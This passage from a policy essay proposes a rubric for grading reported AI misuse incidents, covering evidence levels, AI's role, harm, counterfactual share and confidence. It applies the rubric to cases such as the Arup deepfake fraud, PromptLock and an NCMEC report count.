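The Air Force had an interest in new missiles, but its long-range forecast was closer than its critics might have expected. In a 1961 dissent, it predicted that the Soviets would have about 250 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and US agencies counted 205 to 235 in mid-1964. Interested sources are so influential, according to an explanation published by the Cato Institute, because a few organisations benefit from a threatening picture and argue for it, while everyone shares the cost. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller military. Its explanation may help to show why fears outlast the dangers that caused them, and why governments react slowly to new threats, since presumably nobody has yet built a budget or a product around them.

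Errors were corrected fastest where someone could easily check the facts and had a reason to publish them. Burlington Electric could inspect its own laptop, and the Post corrected its story the same evening. Nobody outside Iraq or the Soviet Union could do a similar check until a war or a defector gave them access.

An error in one direction can also cause a later error in the opposite direction. The Butler review found that British analysts assessing Iraq before 2003 tended to overreact to earlier mistakes, and the US presidential commission found that American analysts remembered how much they had missed in 1991. They had once concluded that Iraq had no programme when it was hiding one, so in 2002 they were slow to believe that the sites were empty because Iraq had nothing to hide.

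## What a severity-and-counterfactual rubric should contain

The agencies that misjudged Iraq and the reporters who misread Vermont's laptop started from some accurate facts but drew the wrong inferences, and readers couldn't tell the facts from the inferences. Graders of AI misuse can reduce this problem by answering each question about a case separately, so that correcting one answer leaves the others in place.

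CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has published a list of what an incident report should contain. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, compiled it from 12 databases and documents on AI harm and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. None of the 12 covered everything on the final list:

- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred;
- the type of harm;
- the technical and human factors behind it, such as deliberate abuse by a user;
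- its severity;
- technical documents about the AI system;
- the context, including safeguards that were already in place;
- the people and organisations involved;
- the response;
- the ethical impact.

Dixon and Frase's severity factors are how acute the harm was, whether anyone can put it right, how long it lasted, how often it happened, how many people it affected, whether it fell mainly on one group, and whether people could refuse or challenge the system's output. They don't turn these factors into a scale of severity levels, which they leave to later work.

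The list omits what would have happened without AI, how sure the reporter is, and what the reporter stands to gain. It includes "exposed population size", but Dixon and Frase define that as the number of people harmed, so the list also lacks a measure of how many people could have been harmed.

### The ten fields

Two standards from outside AI help fill these gaps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees US intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, sets out how they should word their judgements and describe their sources. Medical bodies use the second standard, GRADE, to rate the evidence behind treatments.

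| Field | What the grader records | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Event verified | Refuted, claimed, supported or confirmed | New |
| AI use verified | The same four levels | New |
| AI's role | Incidental, assisting, essential or directing | New levels; CSET has a field for autonomy |
| Realised harm | 1 to 5 in each category, or "none" or "unknown" | MIT tracker's scale, amended |
| Potential harm | The same scale, and what prevented the harm | New as a separate grade; CSET's list includes near misses |
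| Counterfactual | Lowest and highest plausible share of the harm that AI added, against a named baseline | New |
| Exposure and recurrence | Number of attempts or users; single, repeatable or repeated | Adapted from CSET's list and from incident monitoring |
| Confidence | High, moderate, low or very low, for each estimate | ICD 203 and GRADE |
| Source's interest | None apparent, or a gain from a high grade, a low grade or both | Adapted from ICD 203 |
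| Date and next review | Date, deadline, and evidence that would change the grade | Adapted from ICD 203 |

Before filling in any field, the grader writes the claim being graded in one sentence. For example, the discovery of PromptLock was evidence that someone had written ransomware that runs on a language model, but not that criminals were attacking people with it.

### Verifying the event and the AI

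The first two fields use the same four levels:

- **Refuted:** reliable evidence contradicts the claim.
- **Claimed:** somebody has made the claim, but nobody has described evidence that could settle it.
- **Supported:** one party with direct access to evidence, such as logs, files or bank records, has described what it found.
- **Confirmed:** a second party with its own access to evidence agrees, or a court or official inquiry has established the fact.

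A grade above "supported" requires a second party that has seen some evidence for itself. If fifty newspapers repeat a company's threat report, the grade stays at "supported", because they all rely on the company's account, just as a hundred reports based on the Iraqi informant Curveball had only one source.

Grading AI use separately from the loss keeps a well-documented loss from making a guess about AI seem more credible. Most of the attacks in the withdrawn ransomware paper may well have happened, but the claim that they used AI would still have been graded "claimed".

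The levels for AI's role need examples, because the words alone are vague:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | The harm did not depend on anything the AI did | Scammers ask a chatbot for tax advice |
| Assisting | AI did work that the offender could readily have done another way | A phishing gang has a model correct its emails |
| Essential | The method would not have worked in this form without AI | Fraudsters stage a video call with deepfake colleagues |
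| Directing | AI chose the targets or the main steps, and people at most approved them | An AI agent picks its own victims |

The first three levels describe how much the method depended on AI. "Directing" is about who made the decisions, so it isn't simply one step worse than "essential". CSET's early taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database hosts, has a field for how independently a system operated. That field is useful, but it doesn't measure harm, as Anthropic's cases showed.

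Graders will disagree most about the middle levels. The coders for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* similarly found it especially hard to separate improper use from malicious use. A simple rule for doubtful cases is to choose the lower level and note the higher one.

### Grading the harm

The MIT tracker's five-level scale is a reasonable base for grading realised harm, but it needs some changes. Graders need "none" and "unknown" as answers separate from level 1. Extending level 4 up to $100 billion would close the gap in the financial scale. Graders should write the actual sum next to the level, because the bands are wide.

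Written examples make the levels easier to apply. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of medical advice from AI models, gives graders an example at levels 1, 3 and 5 for each type of risk. Advice to stop taking insulin is a 5, and advice to try an over-the-counter saline rinse is a 1. A scale for AI misuse most needs such examples for harms that can't be measured in money. When a fake nude picture of a girl circulates among her classmates, for instance, graders shouldn't have to work out the level from scratch each time.

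The same study uses the highest level in any category as the overall grade rather than adding the levels together, because a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. It separately counts how many categories of risk are present. Under this rule, the Grok deepfakes that scored 3 in several categories would get an overall grade of 3, but the record would also show how many kinds of harm they did.

Potential harm uses the same scale but covers only what this event could credibly have caused, not what the offender might do next. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack would score low on potential harm, and the danger that the group would try again belongs under recurrence. "Repeatable" means that the same offender or others could repeat the misuse, and "repeated" means that somebody has.

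Exposure needs a number, a unit and a period, such as "about 30 organisations targeted in September". When nobody knows the number, the grader writes "unknown", as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends for trends. Neither field fully captures harm that builds up over many small events, so a group of linked cases also needs its own record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its own scale misses such harm because it rates single incidents.

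### Estimating what would have happened without AI

For the counterfactual, the grader names a baseline and estimates what share of the harm AI added to it:

| Level | Share of the harm that AI added |
|---|---|
| Little | Under 10 per cent |
| Some | 10 to 50 per cent |
| Most | 50 to 90 per cent |
| Nearly all | Over 90 per cent |

The grader gives the lowest and highest levels that the evidence allows. For the hypothetical gang that stole $100,000, AI added between nothing and $50,000 to what the gang could have stolen with forged emails and ordinary phone calls, so the entry would be "little to some". If the evidence allows all four levels, the entry should be "unknown". When an attack did no harm, the grader can apply the same levels to the harm it could have done.

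The rubric should include a field for estimating what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can know this for a single crime, since it can't be rerun, but courts make similar estimates whenever they award damages for lost earnings. Anyone who cites a fraud as a reason to regulate AI has already assumed that AI made a difference, and omitting the field would let them do so without defending that assumption.

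A wide range is useful too, because an official can see from it that the case alone can't yet justify a rule about AI. It can also show what evidence is missing. For example, if the top of the range depends on whether a victim would have believed an ordinary phone call, investigators can ask the victim.

The objection applies more strongly to checking grades. Investigators may eventually find out how much money a gang took, but they can only use indirect evidence to test an estimate of what it would have taken without AI. Confidence in this field will therefore usually be lower than in the others.

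### Wording for confidence

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so ICD 203 ties each of them to a range:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is the chance that something happened or will happen, and confidence reflects how strong the evidence for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To keep the two separate, ODNI forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence. A grader might write: "The video call very likely persuaded the employee to pay. Confidence in this judgement is moderate, because it relies on the employee's account."

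Confidence levels also need definitions. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and others from that period stated confidence levels without explaining them. ICD 203 lists what confidence can depend on, including the quantity and quality of sources, but it doesn't define "high" or "low".

GRADE defines four levels of confidence in an estimated effect. High confidence means the true effect is very probably close to the estimate, and moderate confidence means it is probably close but could be substantially different. With low confidence, the true effect may well be substantially different, and with very low confidence it probably is. Reviewers start at "high" for randomised trials and at "low" for most other studies. They then lower the rating for specific weaknesses, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect.

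For AI misuse, a grader could start at "high" when outsiders have checked the records behind an estimate and at "low" when only one party has described them. GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating carry over well:

1. The source had a reason to shade its account, or used a weak method.
2. The sources disagree.
3. The evidence is indirect, for example because it concerns a different model or a different kind of offender.
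4. The plausible range is too wide to support a decision.
5. Someone chose which cases to publish, as AI companies do when they report their most notable ones.

Anthropic's claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in GTG-1002 would start with a rating of "low", because only Anthropic has seen the logs. The rating would then drop to "very low", because Anthropic doesn't state how it counted the work.

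The rubric also records the source's interest in a separate field, so that readers can see it even when it doesn't change the rating. An interest shouldn't automatically lower the rating, because a source that has one may still have good evidence, and may even report something against its own interest. Fraud victims can also have an interest, since a company might rather blame a sophisticated deepfake than its own payment controls.

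### A profile instead of one number

Two cases can need very different responses even if they have the same score. This is a drawback of giving each case a single score, which an official with hundreds of cases to read would naturally prefer.

Suppose a ministry multiplies potential harm by the strength of the evidence for AI use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alleged ricin plot in India might get a 4 for potential harm but only 0.25 for evidence, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Its score would then be 1. The Indore resident who lost about $2,000 to an AI-generated voice suffered a level 1 loss, so that case would also score 1 if the police had fully established how the caller did it.

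The number doesn't show that somebody may have planned a mass poisoning with a chatbot's help, or that a search of the suspect's phone might settle whether they did. A profile that reads "potential harm 4, AI use claimed" makes it clear that the next step is to check the claim. In the Indore case, by contrast, there may be nothing left to find out about the AI.

A single score also depends on the weights chosen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted driverless car incidents by severity and found signs that they might be becoming more severe, even though their number had levelled off. But 96 per cent of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", each with a weight of 10, so a different weight could easily have changed the trend.

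Officials still have to decide which case to look at first, and they can sort the profiles by whichever field suits their purpose. An emergency team might sort by potential harm and recurrence, and a legislator drafting a rule about AI could start with the cases with the highest counterfactual grades.

### Four cases graded

These are grades that the public evidence would support in December 2026:

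| Field | Arup fraud | GTG-1002 | PromptLock | NCMEC count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fraudsters stole $25 million with deepfakes | A state-sponsored group had Claude do most of the work in a spying campaign | Criminals built ransomware that runs on a language model | Companies sent 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in six months |
| Event | Confirmed | Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
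| AI use | Supported | Supported | Confirmed | Refuted for at least 78% of reports |
| AI's role | Essential | Essential | Essential | Incidental in those 78% |
| Realised harm | Financial, 3 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Potential harm | 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 | Unknown |
| Counterfactual and baseline | Some to nearly all; emails and phone calls | Unknown; a team with ordinary hacking tools | Little to some; ordinary ransomware | Unknown; no AI tools |
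| Confidence in the counterfactual | Low | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Exposure and recurrence | Attempts unknown; repeated | About 30 targets; repeated | No known attacks; repeatable | Users unknown; repeated |
| Source's interest | Victim may gain from a high grade for AI | Anthropic may gain from a high or a low grade | ESET may gain from a high grade | NCMEC may gain from a high count |
| Next review | If anyone publishes an analysis of the call | If a victim or government publishes evidence | If criminals adapt the code | When NCMEC publishes its 2026 data |
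| Main reason | The call removed the employee's doubts, but another trick might have worked | Only Anthropic has published evidence from the logs | Academics wrote it, and nobody used it in an attack | One checkbox covered several different things |

Some of these grades are debatable. PromptLock's model wrote and debugged its own scripts, so another grader might choose "directing", though people had set the steps in advance. The 3 for potential harm depends on someone adapting the program and attacking a company with it. The correction revealed who had written the program but didn't change what others could do with it, so that grade stayed the same.

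The NCMEC column fits awkwardly because the rubric is meant for events and the column describes a statistic. A grader can still test the claim by opening a random sample of the reports. Of 20 reports drawn at random from the 485,000, about 16 would have come from Amazon, with no file to inspect. A grader who saw this would not have graded the reports as confirmed AI-generated images.

The grades would have changed as follows:

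| Case | First report | Later | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Event supported (February 2024) | Event confirmed (May 2024) | Police had not named the company; Arup identified itself |
| GTG-1002 | Low confidence that Claude ran most of the routine work (November 2025) | Moderate confidence (September 2026) | Anthropic published similar cases, some with technical details |
| PromptLock | "Criminals built it": claimed (August 2025) | Refuted (September 2025) | The researchers contacted ESET |
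| NCMEC | "AI-generated": claimed (July 2025) | Refuted for at least 78% (January 2026) | Amazon told Bloomberg what it had sent |

In both cases that ended in a refutation, a grader had reasons for caution from the start, without the benefit of hindsight. ESET's announcement described PromptLock as a probable proof of concept. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the university team had uploaded the file to VirusTotal during testing. In the NCMEC case, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had published their findings about the ambiguous checkbox shortly before the New York Times article appeared.

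With a "claimed" grade, a Senate aide could have quickly seen that nobody had yet checked what the reports contained, though the grade might not have stopped the headlines.

### Who should do the grading

AI companies hold most of the evidence, so they might end up grading incidents that involve their own systems. They would have a conflict of interest and would know little about the victims. It would be better if companies supplied the facts and someone else assigned the grades, especially those for the counterfactual and for confidence.

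Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Such an agency could examine logs and publish a grade without making the logs public. Until one exists, universities and incident databases can grade what is public, and companies can publish enough detail for others to dispute their assessments. France's nuclear regulator was able to dispute Japan's grade for Fukushima because it could make its own assessment.

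Strict grading could also discourage disclosure. A company that publishes a detailed threat report would get a grade of "supported", which critics might present as a failure to prove its case, while a rival that publishes nothing would get no grade. Companies already face criticism for how they report. According to The Washington Times, an April 2026 Senate report faulted some technology companies for flooding investigators with innocuous images and others for leaving out details investigators needed.

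Grading could discourage companies from publishing threat reports, since most of these reports are voluntary. Graders can limit this by explaining that "supported" is the highest grade any company can reach alone, and by offering a confidential way to reach "confirmed". They could also publish a list of large AI companies that disclosed no misuse that year, so that readers don't take a lack of disclosures to mean a lack of misuse. If companies still publish less, the alternative is to make more of the reporting compulsory.

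### Testing whether graders agree

A rubric is of little use if two careful people grade the same case differently. Written definitions seem to improve agreement a great deal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had AI models grade the severity of omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Two models from the same family had a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.177 without a written rubric, while two models from different families reached 0.662 with one. The comparison isn't clean because the pairs were different, but one would normally expect models from different families to agree less.

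The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which they agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people decide whether AI was essential in 40 cases:

| | B: essential | B: not essential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: essential | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| A: not essential | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 30 of the 40 cases, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.75. By chance, both would choose "essential" in 20/40 × 18/40 = 0.225 of cases and "not essential" in 20/40 × 22/40 = 0.275, so expected agreement (Pe) is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

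With 40 cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.77, so the graders' true agreement could be poor or quite good. With 200 cases and the same pattern of answers, it would run from 0.38 to 0.62. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* points out that if the interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the agreement. For Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, a common convention is to draw firm conclusions only above 0.8 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.8.

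Each field in the rubric needs its own figure for agreement between graders. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people sorted responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories with an overall kappa of 0.76, but the kappa for one subcategory was only 0.17. An overall figure for this rubric could similarly hide serious disagreement about the counterfactual because graders easily agree on the date.

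Having graders answer factual questions instead of choosing a level may also help. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. The calculated band matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 ratings. For this rubric, "Has anyone besides the source examined the logs?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is the event confirmed?"

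The graders should work alone and without seeing the headline. Commentary in news reports misled the MIT tracker's model, and it probably misleads people too. One way to test this is to randomly assign half the graders to read each article with its headline and the other half to read it without. If the graders who see "first AI-powered ransomware" rate the potential harm a level higher, the definitions don't do enough to keep the headline from affecting the grade.

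Perfect agreement between graders can be a sign of a flawed test. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer who hadn't seen the author's labels matched them on all 20 incidents, but the engineer worked from short descriptions that may already have pointed towards an answer. When one pair of raters for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reached a kappa of 1, the researchers suspected that labels had leaked and didn't rely on the result. Graders should therefore read the original evidence, and the rubric's writers should test it on cases they didn't use while writing it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to hold back a set of incidents for this purpose, because it refined its model's instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them.

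Graders can also agree and still be wrong. In the study of clinical notes, both models graded more severely with the rubric than without it. In *One note in three* (2026), a doctor used the same rubric to grade 20 items without seeing the models' grades. The doctor gave the same grade as the models on 14 items, but agreed on only three of the seven that the models had graded critical.

### Checking grades against what happened

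A year later, someone should compare each initial grade with what investigators have since learned. If graders called 40 claims "likely", meaning a 55 to 80 per cent chance of being true, 22 to 32 of them should have turned out to be true.

The direction of the revisions is informative too. If later evidence changed 20 grades for realised harm and lowered 18 of them, the first grades were probably inflated. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about once in 2,500 tries. This test doesn't work for estimates of the probability of rare disasters. If astronomers correctly estimate that an asteroid has a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, their estimate will still fall to zero 97 times out of 100.

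ICD 203 also has analysts explain how a new judgement differs from the previous one. A misuse database could do the same by keeping old grades visible and adding a line on what changed. Someone who cited the first grade could then see that it is out of date.

### Matching the evidence to the policy

Grading takes time, and some threats can't wait. In an emergency, a grader can fill in three fields within an hour: whether someone in a position to know has at least claimed that the event happened, how bad it could be, and whether it could happen again. The other fields can be filled in later. Even a short check can be worth the delay, since one phone call to the contractor would have ended the Illinois water pump story.

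How much evidence an official needs before acting depends on the measure's cost and the harm it could prevent. Suppose a measure costs C and, if the threat is real, would prevent harm worth B. It is worth taking when the probability that the threat is real exceeds C / B. A warning that costs banks $200,000 in staff time and could prevent $20 million in fraud is worth issuing at any probability above 1 per cent. A law that costs $60 million a year and could prevent $80 million in losses needs a probability above 75 per cent.

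For a rule that restricts AI, B includes only the harm that AI added. If AI added a quarter of the $80 million, the law would prevent $20 million of harm at a cost of $60 million, which wouldn't be justified even if the threat were certain. So the counterfactual can be left blank for a warning, but a law about AI requires an estimate of it.

| Action | Minimum evidence | What can remain unknown | Condition |
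|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency warning | Event claimed by someone in a position to know; severe potential harm or harm in progress | Whether AI was used, and what it added | State what nobody has confirmed, and update within days |
| Temporary measure | Event and AI use supported; method repeatable | The exact share that AI added; total exposure | Set an end date, and collect the missing evidence before then |
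| Lasting law about AI | Event and AI use confirmed in several unrelated cases; counterfactual above "little" even at the low end; an estimate of exposure | Precise totals | Schedule a review |

A law that isn't specifically about AI, such as one requiring telephone checks on large payments, can be justified without assessing the counterfactual. The first headline about NCMEC's reports could have justified a question to Amazon, and perhaps a temporary increase in staff, but no permanent change.

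GRADE provides a precedent for acting on weak evidence. It rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence, and allows a strong recommendation on poor evidence in some cases, such as when a patient's life is in danger. The people who issue such a recommendation have to explain why.

A rubric based on incidents also has a serious limitation, because it misses catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Grading potential harm and near misses helps, but only if there has been an event to grade. A record with no catastrophes is less reassuring than it looks. If 300 groups independently tried to build a biological weapon with AI and all of them failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 / n after n failures and no successes, with 95 per cent confidence.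 If one success would kill 10,000 people, a 1 per cent chance amounts to 100 expected deaths per attempt.

For dangers of that kind, officials shouldn't wait for several confirmed cases. Trials with volunteers and tests of the models can replace incident grades, provided that graders describe the limits of this evidence just as carefully. A law passed on that evidence would rest on a forecast, and legislators should record what result would lead them to relax it.
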